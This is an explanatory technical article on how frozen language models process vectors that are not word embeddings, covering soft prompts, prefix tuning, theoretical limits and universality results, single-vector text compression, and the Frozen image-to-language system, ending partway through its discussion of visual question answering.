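# How frozen language models read soft prompts and inputs projected from images and other modalities

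## How a language model can take in vectors that are not words

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its input and output are words, but it computes on vectors, which are lists of numbers of a fixed length. An engineer can therefore feed a vector directly into the model's layers, even one that matches no entry in the model's vocabulary. Researchers do this in two main ways. Some train a handful of input vectors, called a soft prompt, to steer the model towards a task. Others train a map that turns the output of an image or audio encoder into vectors for the language model. In both cases the language model can stay frozen, meaning that its own weights do not change during this training.

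It is a little surprising that a model trained only on text can caption photographs with no change to its weights. This is possible because the model converts the words of a sentence into vectors at the input, and its later layers work only with those vectors.

### From a sentence to a prediction

A tokenizer cuts text such as "Apples are usually" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) connected an image encoder to a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A language model holds a table with one row of numbers per token, and it replaces each token with its row, called the token embedding. The embedding for "apples" is the same in a recipe and in a physics problem, because at this stage the model has only looked the word up.

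The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes these layers for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. At the position of "usually", for example, it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, multiplies the vectors there by a learned matrix, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. If "Apples" gets a large weight, information about apples arrives at "usually". The weights come from products between the vectors, so a vector's contents affect both the weights and the information that is moved. The feed-forward part works on each position alone. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting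 number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The paper describes the columns of the first matrix as pattern detectors, and the rows of the second as what the layer adds when a pattern is present.

Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there:

x ← x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x ← x + feed-forward(x)

The running total at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. After a few layers, the vector at "usually" contains a good deal of information about apples and about sentences of this kind. Such a vector is called a contextual representation, unlike the fixed embedding from the table.

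After the last layer, the model multiplies the last position's vector by an unembedding matrix, which gives a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Ideally, "red" gets a high probability. To continue the text, the model picks a token, appends its embedding to the sequence, and repeats the process.

### Only the lookup needs a word

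On the way in, the vocabulary matters at exactly one point, the lookup. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues make this explicit by writing the model as two functions: g turns each token into an embedding, and f, the transformer proper, turns a sequence of embeddings into scores. Nothing in f checks whether its inputs came from g. It needs vectors of the right length, and that is all. (The output side stays tied to the vocabulary, which is why such a system produces text whatever goes in.)

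A toy model with three numbers per vector shows what happens to an input that is not a word. Its vocabulary contains "apples", "bananas" and "taxis", and its coordinates stand loosely for fruit, red and yellow. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and a single coordinate rarely has such a clear meaning. The toy model's first layer has a fruit unit, which outputs the first coordinate, and a colour unit, which subtracts the third from the second. The example input is 60% of the vector for "apples" plus 40% of the vector for "bananas".

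| Input | Vector | Fruit unit | Colour unit | Cosine similarity to the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apples | (4, 3, 0) | 4 | 3 | 0.94 |
| bananas | (4, 0, 3) | 4 | −3 | 0.86 |
| taxis | (0, 0, 5) | 0 | −5 | 0.26 |
| mixture | (4, 1.8, 1.2) | 4 | 0.6 | 1 |

The layer has no row for the mixture and does not need one. The fruit unit gives the value it gives for any fruit, and the colour unit lands in between. (Cosine similarity, in the last column, measures how nearly two vectors point the same way, with 1 for the same direction.)

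Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, tested inputs that match no known token on Llama 3 and several other models, without changing any weights. They replaced one word of a prompt with a vector on the straight line between the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas". For "Are ★ red?", where the star marks the vector, the output moved smoothly from "yes" to "no" as the vector moved from apples to bananas. All along the line, the model treated the vector as a fruit. For "The most common colour for ★ is", Llama 3 answered "green" in the middle. Marro and colleagues take this to mean that the model has knowledge of a fruit between the two that is neither red nor yellow. A simpler explanation seems just as good. Unripe bananas and many apples are green, so a blend of the two may favour the colour they share. Under either explanation, the later layers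 responded in an orderly way to an input that no text could have produced.

Mixtures of word embeddings are an easy case, though, because they lie between words by construction. In *Stream of Belief* (Yao, Dong and Du, 2026), copies of a frozen model exchange vectors of this kind instead of text. If the model gives answer A a probability of 0.55, B 0.30 and C 0.15, the vector is the sum of the three answers' embeddings weighted by those probabilities, so it needs no trained map. On a set of logic questions, the vectors were close to ordinary token embeddings. Their average cosine distance (one minus the similarity) from the nearest one was only 0.020 at the start and about 0.0003 after sixteen rounds of exchange.

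Even so, a model can accept a vector without making good use of it. According to *CoTS* (2026), a method for blending such mixtures with ordinary tokens, repeatedly feeding mixtures back into a frozen model can push its internal vectors away from their usual range and make its text unstable or repetitive. In baselines reported by Yao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each ran alone on their own mixtures. Both models accepted the vectors, but Qwen3-8B solved 5.5% of a set of grade-school maths problems, while Llama-3.1-8B solved 81.5%. The exact gap may not mean much, because baseline scores depend heavily on settings.

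Tsimpoukelli and colleagues call the transformer "modality-agnostic", which is true in the sense that it accepts any vector of the right size. This does not guarantee useful results, since even a vector of random numbers would pass through every layer and produce a set of probabilities. Modern models normalise each vector to a standard scale before every attention or feed-forward step, so a vector ten times too long does not reach the matrices ten times too large. Normalisation does not correct the vector's direction in the same way, so training has to find a useful one.

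### Training the input through fixed weights

In ordinary training, the model makes a prediction, and a loss measures how far it was from the correct text. The gradient of the loss shows whether to increase or decrease each weight to lower the loss, and the optimiser changes all the weights slightly in those directions.

Freezing changes only the last step. In the plain account that Lester and Constant (2022), in *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts*, give of the procedure, the error still travels back through the whole model, but the update goes only to the new input vectors. This is possible because the loss depends on the input as well as on the weights, and one can differentiate with respect to either. Write v for the new vectors, θ for the model's fixed weights, and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the correct text. The loss is the negative log-probability of that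 text:

L = −[ log p_θ(y₁ | v) + log p_θ(y₂ | v, y₁) + … ]

If v is itself what we want to learn, each training step subtracts a small multiple of ∂L/∂v from v. If a network with weights φ produces v from an image, the same quantity goes one link further back by the chain rule:

∂L/∂φ = ∂L/∂v · ∂v/∂φ

The weights θ enter into ∂L/∂v, since the calculation runs backwards through every layer, but no step ever alters them.

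In the toy model, suppose the correct next word after the mixture is "red", and the model's score for "red" is the value of the colour unit, currently 0.6. The derivative of that score with respect to the input is (0, 1, −1), the same as the unit's weights. A step of size 0.5 in that direction moves the input from (4, 1.8, 1.2) to (4, 2.3, 0.7) and raises the score to 1.6, without changing the unit's weights.

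The same principle applies to a model with billions of weights. The weights stay fixed while training searches for input vectors that make the model produce the wanted text. Training can move a vector by any amount in any direction, but it can't adjust a word this way because the vocabulary has nothing a small step away from "apples". The loss depends only on how well the vector produces the right text, so the vector need not resemble a word or mean anything to a person. The method also requires access to the model's internals, because training runs the calculation backwards through them.

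A sequence can mix word embeddings with other vectors. In *INTACT* (2026), a method for shortening a model's written reasoning, a frozen model receives the ordinary embeddings of a question followed by sixteen vectors from a trained encoder. Attention applies the same arithmetic to both kinds of vector, so later positions draw on both.

### Putting a vector back into words

Once a trained vector works, the two simplest ways to investigate what it means both compare it with something the model already has for every token.

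Nearest-token reading lists the tokens in the embedding table whose embeddings are closest to the vector, usually by cosine similarity. For the toy mixture, it returns "apples" at 0.94, then "bananas" at 0.86. Keeping only the top entry would lose the banana part. The method assumes that the vector is in the same space as the input embeddings and that closeness there reflects similar meaning. This is a fair starting point for a vector at the input layer, but it becomes more doubtful deeper in the model, where the layers have added much that has no counterpart in the table.

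The logit lens works at the output end of the model. It takes a vector from a middle layer and passes it straight to the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this leaves out everything the remaining layers would add to the vector before unembedding. The method works reasonably well on GPT-2. On two other language models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top result in more than half of the layers was often just the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was strongly biased towards certain tokens until the very end of the network. Belrose and colleagues attribute part of the problem to drift, meaning that layers far apart encode information differently, so a matrix made for the last layer can decode an early layer's vectors wrongly. To address this, their tuned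 lens trains a small correction for each layer.

The two methods can give different words for the same vector even when both work correctly, because nearest-token reading finds the input tokens the vector resembles, while unembedding finds the output tokens it would favour. Elhage and colleagues point out that unembedding is not the reverse of embedding. In a model with no layers, embedding a token and immediately unembedding it should give the words likely to follow it, so "Barack" leads to "Obama". Nearest-token reading of the same vector returns "Barack". *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) identifies two limits that the methods share. Both can return only single tokens, which are often fragments of words, and both compare vectors from every layer with the same fixed set of reference vectors.

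A sparse autoencoder describes a model's internal vectors using directions it learns, called features, instead of the model's vocabulary. It is a separate network, trained to reconstruct each vector as a weighted sum of a few features from a very large set. The training loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on those weights, which keeps most features at zero for any given input. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. People then label a feature by looking at what activates it. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Claude 3 Sonnet was built to accept images, so this result does not show what happens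 inside a frozen text-only model, but it does show a way to investigate one. In a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, treat each label as a hypothesis to test, and warn that a feature can be easy to interpret, or useful for steering a model, without being part of the computation the model normally performs.

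### What a correct answer leaves open

Suppose a frozen model receives vectors made from a photograph and writes "a red apple on a table". The learned map may have produced vectors close to the embeddings of "red", "apple" and "table", leaving the model to add only the grammar. Or the vectors may resemble no word embeddings but still activate features for apples and redness that the model had already learned from text. The photograph may also have mattered less than it seems, since a language model can predict a fair amount of a caption from the way captions are usually worded.

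A correct response to a new vector, such as an accurate image caption, does not by itself show what the learned map did and what the frozen model already contained. Experiments on this question test whether the model uses the input, whether a person can read the input, or whether the input still works outside the conditions it was trained under. Training optimizes only for the first of these, and only on the training examples.

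## Soft prompts and prefixes: training the input instead of the model

In 2021 the usual way to adapt a language model to a task was fine-tuning, which trains all of its weights further on examples of the task. Each task then needs its own full copy of the model. A written prompt needs no extra copies, but it gave much worse results. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) compares scores on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, scored 71.8 with a prompt and a few examples, while a fine-tuned T5-XXL, a sixteenth of its size, scored 89.3. Two methods from that year aimed to match fine-tuning's results without a copy of the model for each task. They leave the model frozen and use gradient descent to find the context that goes in front of the text.

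### Prefix tuning

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) builds on the fact that ordinary context already steers a model. Putting "Barack" in the context makes "Obama" far more probable as the next word, without changing any weights. Li and Liang proposed that some other context might make a model carry out a whole task, such as turning the table "name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop" into the sentence "Starbucks serves coffee." Written instructions for this failed on GPT-2, so they trained the context instead of writing it.

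Prefix tuning works inside the attention part of each layer, which computes a query, a key and a value vector for every position. The product of one position's query with another's key gives a score, the softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the weights determine how much of each position's value is passed on. A prefix adds a few extra positions in front of the text. Training sets their keys and values directly, separately for each layer, so the model computes nothing for these positions. The words of the text attend to them just as they attend to earlier words.

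Training changes only these numbers, and the model uses the same prefix for every table. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, and its keys and values have 1,024 numbers each, so each prefix position contains 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers. Five positions contain about 250,000, the size Li and Liang give for two of their three table tasks. The model has 345 million weights.

Training those numbers directly was unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate and starting values. Li and Liang therefore trained a shorter vector for each prefix position (512 numbers for the table tasks) together with a large feed-forward network that expands it into all the keys and values. After training, only the network's output is needed, so the network can be discarded. This reparameterisation produces no prefixes that direct training couldn't in principle reach, so its benefit must come from how training searches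 for a good one. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Revisiting Prefix-tuning*. The network produces each key and its value from the same short vector, and they show that this shared structure lets training estimate a good prefix from fewer examples. *Investigating the Effectiveness of HyperTuning via Gisting* (2024) also found a benefit. Its reparameterised prefixes beat directly trained ones from every starting point tried, although they also had many more parameters to train.

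On descriptions of restaurants, GPT-2 Medium scored 69.7 BLEU with a prefix and 68.2 with full fine-tuning. (BLEU measures overlap with human-written references, up to 100.) On a more varied collection of tables, the two methods scored about the same, at 46.4 and 46.2. When another model, BART, summarised news articles, the prefix did worse than fine-tuning, scoring 36.05 against 37.25 on ROUGE-L, a similar overlap measure, even though the prefix was twenty times larger, relative to the model. Li and Liang point out that the articles were 17 times longer than the tables, and that summarising may be harder. With 50 to 500 training examples, prefixes led fine-tuning by 2.9 BLEU on average, and the lead shrank as the data grew.

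In smaller experiments, Li and Liang trained vectors at the input layer only, leaving the model to compute everything above them. Ten such vectors scored 62.2 on the restaurant task and twenty scored 61.9, so adding vectors did not make up for training only at the input layer. Placing the trained positions between the table and the sentence also lowered the score slightly, to between 66.7 and 67.9. Positions there can influence how the model writes the sentence but not how it processes the table.

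Longer prefixes helped up to about 10 positions for tables and 200 for summaries. Beyond those lengths, training loss kept falling but test scores dropped slightly, which looks like overfitting. The prefix's starting values mattered most when training data was scarce. Starting from the model's internal vectors for real words worked much better than random numbers, and even irrelevant words such as "elephant" helped.

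### Prompt tuning and the size of the model

Lester and colleagues' method, prompt tuning, trains a soft prompt directly, with no auxiliary network, and adds it only at the input layer. In T5-XXL, which has 11 billion weights, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 trained numbers.

Li and Liang's experiment suggested that training only the input would work poorly, and for small models it did. Lester and colleagues trained prompts of 100 vectors for five sizes of T5 and found that prompt tuning did clearly worse than fine-tuning on the smaller models. The gap narrowed as the models grew. At 11 billion weights, prompt tuning matched even a version of T5 fine-tuned on all eight SuperGLUE tasks together, with over 20,000 times fewer task-specific parameters. The two papers' results are easier to reconcile because Li and Liang used a model of 345 million weights,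 though they tested it on a different kind of task.

Prompt length and starting values also mattered less in larger models. Most of the models needed more than one vector to do well and gained little beyond 20, but T5-XXL gave strong results with just one. Lester and colleagues tried starting the vectors from random numbers, embeddings of common words, and embeddings of the possible answers, such as "true" and "false". The answer words, which often stayed among the trained vectors' nearest tokens, worked best in smaller models, but all three choices did equally well in the largest. They suggest that a larger model needs less of a signal to produce a given behaviour.

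Except with the largest model, these results depended on further training of T5's weights before they were frozen. T5 was originally trained to fill marked gaps in its input by listing the missing pieces between markers, so it had never had to write ordinary text. Fine-tuning easily changes this behavior, but a soft prompt often could not. Without the further training, on many tasks the middle-sized models never produced a valid answer and scored 0%, either copying part of the input or writing nothing. Lester and colleagues therefore trained T5 to continue ordinary text for another 100,000 steps, a tenth as many as in its original training, before freezing it.

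Because prompts are small, a single frozen model can process a batch of requests that each carry a different prompt. It can also answer the same question with five prompts trained separately for the same task, then combine the answers by vote. This raised T5-XXL's average SuperGLUE score from 90.5 to 91.3. Prompt-tuned models also often performed better than fine-tuned models on text from unfamiliar domains.

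### What a prefix can change in one attention layer

These scores leave open what the added vectors do to the computation. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked it out for a single attention layer. Their analysis concerns prefixes, but it covers soft prompts too. In a model that reads from left to right, the positions of a soft prompt come first and cannot attend to the text after them. Their vectors in the deeper layers are therefore the same for every input, and a prefix could supply those same vectors directly. The reverse is not true, because most prefixes contain deeper vectors that no soft prompt would produce. (T5's encoder reads in both directions, so there the deeper vectors at the prompt's positions do vary with the text.)

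Take one attention head, which is one of the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. Let s_ij be the score between position i and position j. Without a prefix, the attention weight from i to j is

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_r exp(s_ir)

where the sum runs over the content, meaning the real words that i can attend to. A prefix of one position, numbered 0, adds one term to the denominator. Call the weight that the prefix receives α_i:

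α_i = exp(s_i0) / [exp(s_i0) + Σ_r exp(s_ir)]

The numerators for the content positions have not changed, so each content weight shrinks by the same factor:

A′_ij = (1 − α_i) A_ij

The head's output at position i is the weighted sum of the values. If t_i is the output without the prefix and v₀ is the prefix's value vector, the new output is

t′_i = α_i v₀ + (1 − α_i) t_i

Suppose a position attends to two words whose exponentiated scores are 3 and 2. Dividing each score by their total of 5 gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Adding a prefix with an exponentiated score of 5 raises the total to 10, so the prefix gets a weight of 0.5 and the words' weights fall to 0.3 and 0.2. The first word still gets 1.5 times as much attention as the second, and no choice of prefix would change that ratio.

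To see the effect on the output, let the two values be the toy vectors for apples, (4, 3, 0), and bananas, (4, 0, 3). Without the prefix, the head outputs 0.6 of one plus 0.4 of the other, which is the familiar mixture (4, 1.8, 1.2). Give the prefix the value (0, 6, 0), a strong dose of red. The output becomes half of that plus half of the mixture:

0.5 × (0, 6, 0) + 0.5 × (4, 1.8, 1.2) = (2, 3.9, 0.6)

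The colour unit, which subtracts yellow from red, now outputs 3.3 instead of 0.6, so the later layers receive a much stronger signal for red. The fruit unit's output drops from 4 to 2 because attention to the prefix reduces the words' contribution.

So a prefix of length one pushes the layer's output towards a fixed vector. The text affects the size of the push, through α_i, but not the vector it pushes towards. Since the softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, the prefix always has some effect. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves the related result that no prefix leaves a head's output unchanged on every input. Fine-tuning can do more because it changes the matrices that produce queries and keys. For example, it could change attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.1 and 0.9.

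With a longer prefix, the fixed vector becomes a blend of several value vectors, and the blend can differ from one input to the next, which potentially adds a lot of flexibility. But when Petrov and colleagues looked at trained prefixes, they found that attention was spread over the prefix positions in nearly the same way whatever the input. They suspect a conflict between keys and values, because in their formulation a single vector produces both the key, which determines how much attention the position attracts, and the value, which determines the direction in which it shifts the output. In Li and Liang's version the keys and values are separate numbers, so this cannot be the whole explanation there. The formula for the output holds in both versions.

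The limit on relative attention applies within one layer, for given inputs to that layer. The next layer receives outputs that the prefix has already shifted, so its attention can change. Ignoring the feed-forward part and the running total of the residual stream, and writing H for the frozen product of the next layer's query and key matrices, the score between positions i and j becomes, up to a constant factor,

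α_i α_j v₀ᵀHv₀ + (1 − α_i) α_j t_iᵀHv₀ + α_i (1 − α_j) v₀ᵀHt_j + (1 − α_i)(1 − α_j) t_iᵀHt_j

The third term lets the prefix raise the score of every position j that holds a certain kind of content, such as a number. Only the last term compares the content of the two positions, and it does so through the same frozen H. A prefix in one layer can therefore redirect attention in the next, but it cannot give the model a new way of matching one word with another, as fine-tuning can by changing H.

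Later measurements on full-sized models are consistent with this account, but they cast doubt on how much the limit matters. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that trained prefixes changed the attention patterns of large language models considerably, and longer prefixes changed them more, yet performance stayed poor. It concludes that fixed attention patterns are not the reason and points instead to the α in the formula. A prefix that is long relative to the text takes so much attention that too little is left for the text, while a short prefix before a long text has little effect.

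### Old skills and new ones

If a prefix mostly shifts a layer's output, it should be good at selecting a task the model can already do and poor at teaching it a new one. Petrov and colleagues tested this on small transformers they trained from scratch on lists of digits, so they knew exactly what each model had learned.

| Model | Task for the prefix | In the original training? | Accuracy with prefix |
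|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | Sort in descending order | No, only ascending | 0% |
| 1 layer, 4 heads | Sort ascending, sort descending, add 1, or add 2 | Yes, all four | 90–98% |
| 40 layers, 4 heads | Sort ascending, then add 1 | Only the two steps separately | 93% |
| 40 layers, 4 heads | Replace each digit by how often it occurs | No | 1% |

The first model sorted ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort them into descending order with 85% accuracy, but a prefix trained for the same task never produced a correct answer. The prefix failed because the model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, as its attention patterns show, and a prefix cannot reverse that order in a one-layer model.

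The second model was trained on four tasks equally often, with nothing in the input to indicate which one applied. Without a prefix, it was right about a quarter of the time on each. A prefix of a single position was enough to select the task. Petrov and colleagues plotted the attention layer's output at the last input digit, where the model selects a task. The points for different tasks were mixed together without a prefix but formed a separate cluster for each task with one. The likely explanation is that the attention layer prepares all four answers at once, and the prefix shifts that layer's output in a way that determines which answer the feed-forward part produces.

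The third and fourth rows come from a deeper model with a prefix of 12 positions. The model had never sorted a list and then added one, but it had learned both steps, and the prefix combined them. Counting how often each digit occurs (so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1) needs a different operation, finding other copies of the same digit. This task is simple enough that a transformer with two layers and two heads can solve it exactly, but a 12-position prefix scored 0% in a four-layer model. LoRA, which adds a small trainable change to the weight matrices, reached 92% in that model with the same number of trainable parameters, so a shortage of parameters does not explain the prefix's failure.

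Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy models. The derivation explains why the one-layer model fails, but it does not rule out a prefix that would work for the deeper ones, where the experiment shows only that training did not find one. It is also hard to say what counts as a new task for a model trained on a large part of the internet, which probably includes examples of sorting in every direction. In the table-to-text experiments, by comparison, the tables were surely not in GPT-2's training data, but the model could already write about restaurants, and a prefix was enough to connect the tables to that ability.

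Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar conclusion from probability theory. In their account, a model trained on many tasks behaves like a Bayesian predictor. It assigns a probability to each task it might be facing, and a prompt acts as evidence that shifts those probabilities. The four-task model fits this account well, since it starts with equal probabilities and the prefix moves nearly all of the probability to one task. No evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. Accordingly, Genewein and colleagues find that for some tasks no prompt can produce optimal predictions, which require changing the weights.

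### Proofs that a prompt can do anything

Another line of theory seems to show the opposite, that the right prompt can make a fixed transformer compute practically any function. In the same 2023 paper, Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which a single free vector at the start can produce any sequence of a given length, whereas a single text token can lead to at most as many different continuations as there are tokens in the vocabulary. The network only has to read the answer off the vector, because each coordinate stores one token of it, in order. The advantage is more modest in real models. Putting each of LLaMA-7B's 32,000 tokens first gave 24,426 different continuations, while a non-exhaustive search over free vectors found 46,812.

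In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) prove a broader result for Lipschitz functions, whose output cannot change faster than some fixed rate. They divide the possible inputs and outputs into a fine grid. Only finitely many functions exist on a grid, so they build a transformer that contains all of them and use the prompt to pick one. A more accurate approximation needs a finer grid and therefore a larger transformer.

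Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, showed that a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function on a sphere as closely as desired, given a long enough prefix. The prefix contains many reference points on the sphere, each with the output that the function should have there. Attention compares the input with every reference point and averages their outputs, giving the most weight to the closest points. The prefix could need to be enormous, though. In the simplest case their theorem covers, a sphere of dimension 8, the prefix length that guarantees a given error grows as that error to the power of −378, so halving the error multiplies the length by 2³⁷⁸. This is an upper bound, and far shorter prefixes may be enough in practice.

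This is consistent with the derivation above. The construction relies on how the input attends to the prefix, as Petrov (2025) explains in *Universal In-context Approximation*, and never changes how the words attend to one another. In the formula, each input spreads its attention over the prefix positions differently, so the blend of their values, and therefore the direction of the push, depends on the input. A long prefix allows this flexibility in theory, but the trained prefixes hardly used it.

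The larger difference is in the weights. These theorems show that some transformer exists for which every function has a suitable prompt, but they don't show that GPT-2 or Llama is such a transformer. Petrov and colleagues state that they constructed the weights of their "pretrained" model, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) describes the earlier universality proofs as relying on synthetic weights designed to make prompt tuning work. *Ask, and it shall be given* also relies on constructed weights to prove that a single finite transformer can carry out any computation given the right text prompt. Wang and colleagues also study a given single-layer transformer, rather than one they designed, and find simple sets of examples that no prompt of any length can make it memorise. Petrov's thesis leaves open whether ordinary training ever produces a universal model.

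The model's weights don't have to be designed, at least in a simple case. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that a single attention layer with random weights can approximate a broad class of smooth functions if it gets the right soft prompt. They calculate the prompt by solving systems of equations, and the layer then averages over nearby examples, much as in the 2024 construction. There is a trade-off between the number of prompt vectors, their magnitudes, and the width of the layer.

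This theorem makes universality less relevant to the question of why soft prompts work so well. A random layer has learned nothing, so the prompt has to contain all the information about the function. In Lester and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a single vector of 4,096 numbers gave strong results on reading comprehension because T5-XXL had already learned to interpret text.

### How much one vector can hold

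In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a frozen model can take from a single input vector. They trained a separate vector for each text, placing it in front of the text and adjusting it for up to 5,000 steps, or until the frozen model predicted every token of the text correctly. The method is prompt tuning with a single training example. For the larger models and longer texts, it took 10 to 20 minutes per text on one high-end graphics processor.

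The main measure is the greatest length at which the model still predicts more than 99% of the tokens, tested on 50 book passages per length. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 1,568 tokens, around three pages of print. Llama-3.2-1B reached 512 tokens and Pythia-160M reached 80. Size alone did not determine the result, since Pythia-2.8B is larger than Llama-3.2-1B but reached only 128.

A language model can guess many words of a book without help, so Kuratov and colleagues ran two checks. Llama-3.1-8B did equally well on fan fiction published after October 2024, which it could not have seen in training. It still reproduced 792 tokens from random lists of words, which offer no context to guess from. The vector also reduced the model's total uncertainty about a text by similar amounts, averaging 4,866 on the paper's scale for books, 4,769 for fan fiction and 4,541 for random words. So one vector supplies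 a roughly fixed amount of information, and predictable text needs less of it per word.

More vectors hold more text, nearly in proportion. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors. The models use only part of the vectors' capacity. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each could in theory specify about 3,860 tokens from Llama's vocabulary, but the vectors for book passages raised the number of correctly predicted tokens by about 1,094 on average, a little over a quarter of that. The compression reduces only the number of input positions, and the vector takes up slightly more disk space than the text.

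The test is also somewhat easier than it sounds, because the model predicts each token from the vector and the correct preceding tokens, even if it predicted some of those wrongly. At 99% accuracy, a passage of 1,568 tokens may include up to 15 errors, and when the model generates text from its own output, a single error can throw off everything after it. The model reproduces the whole passage from the vector alone only if every prediction is right.

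A model that can reproduce a text from a vector may not be able to use the text's content. Kuratov and colleagues did not test whether a model can answer questions about a passage stored this way, and they say it is unclear whether the vectors are useful for other tasks. The structure of the vectors gives some reason to doubt that they are. Training again on the same 64-token text from a new random start usually produced a very different vector, often no closer to the first than to the vector for a different text. Every straight line they checked between two vectors for the same text passed through points where the model made errors. By contrast, the model treated every point on Marro and colleagues' line from apples to bananas as a fruit. A vector found by this kind of search seems to act more as a specific input that makes the model output the passage than as a summary of it.

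The search also requires the text itself and takes thousands of steps for each new text. Methods that use a trained encoder to produce the vectors in one pass had generally compressed no more than about ten tokens into each vector without loss.

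## Frozen: an image encoder trained through a fixed language model

A soft prompt is the same for every example of a task. In their system, Frozen, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues replaced it with vectors that a second network computes from each image, so the frozen language model's input varies with the image. Earlier researchers had also mapped images into a language model's input space, but they then fine-tuned the language model on images and text together. Frozen's language model processes images with weights it learned from text alone.

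### From a photograph to two vectors

Frozen's language model is a transformer with 7 billion weights, trained on C4, a public collection of web text. Its image encoder is NF-ResNet-50, a convolutional network that starts from random weights. The encoder turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into one vector. A single linear map turns that vector into 2 × D numbers, where D is the length of a token embedding, and these are split in half to give two vectors, i₁ and i₂. Each of these vectors stands in for a token and is called a visual token, and the map that produces them is called a projector. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues tried one, two and four visual tokens per image, and two worked best.

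The training data was Conceptual Captions, about three million captioned images from the web. Suppose a photograph's caption is "A small red boat on the water". The language model receives i₁ and i₂, followed by the caption's tokens, and training raises the probability of the caption, with the same loss as for a soft prompt. The gradient at i₁ and i₂ continues back through the projector into the encoder, and only the weights of the projector and encoder change.

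The encoder therefore learns without any object labels. If a red boat and a blue boat produce the same two vectors, the frozen model cannot predict "red" for one and "blue" for the other, and the loss stays high until the encoder separates them. Nothing in the loss pushes the encoder to record details that captions seldom mention. Results on held-out captions usually peaked just after one pass through the data, or about 23,000 updates of 128 pairs each. (Many later systems start from an encoder that can already recognise images and train little more than the projector.)

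As with a soft prompt, the text after i₁ and i₂ cannot affect what the model computes at their positions, so the two vectors have to work for every question about the picture.

### Images in the middle of a text

During training, each sequence has one image, always at the start. After training, Frozen accepts several images with text between them, so a user can show it worked examples before asking a question. Handling several images this way depends on how the language model represents word order.

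The original transformer adds a vector for "position 1", "position 2" and so on to the embeddings. Under that scheme, the encoder would train only with images at positions 1 and 2. An image at position 30 would arrive with a position vector that had never accompanied an image before. Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018), in *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, proposed representing the distance between two positions instead. Frozen uses a version of this idea from *Transformer-XL*, by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019). Apart from a scaling factor, the attention score between position i and an earlier position j is

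s_ij = q_i·k_j + q_i·r_(i−j) + a·k_j + b·r_(i−j)

Here q_i and k_j are the query and key, computed from the contents of positions i and j, r_(i−j) represents the distance between them, and a and b are learned vectors that are the same at every position. The first term compares the two contents. The second adjusts the score for distance depending on the content at i, and the last two adjust it for the content at j and for distance, whatever the content at i. Position affects these terms only through the distance i−j, so in the first layer a word's score for the image just before it is the same whether they appear at the start of a text or 50 words in.

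This removes only one of the differences between training and use. In use, the softmax still divides attention between the newest image and all the earlier images and text, which never happens in Frozen's training.

### How much comes from the picture

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained Frozen to caption pictures, then tested whether it could answer questions about them. The model receives a picture and a text such as "Question: What colour is the car? Answer:", and continues the text. In some tests, it first receives one or four complete examples, each with a picture, question and answer.

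The questions are from VQAv2, a dataset designed to make guessing harder. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is" in the dataset's first version. They rebalanced it by adding a similar picture with a different answer for most questions. Even on the new version, answering "yes" to every question scores 24.04, and a model trained on the questions and answers without the pictures scores 43.01.

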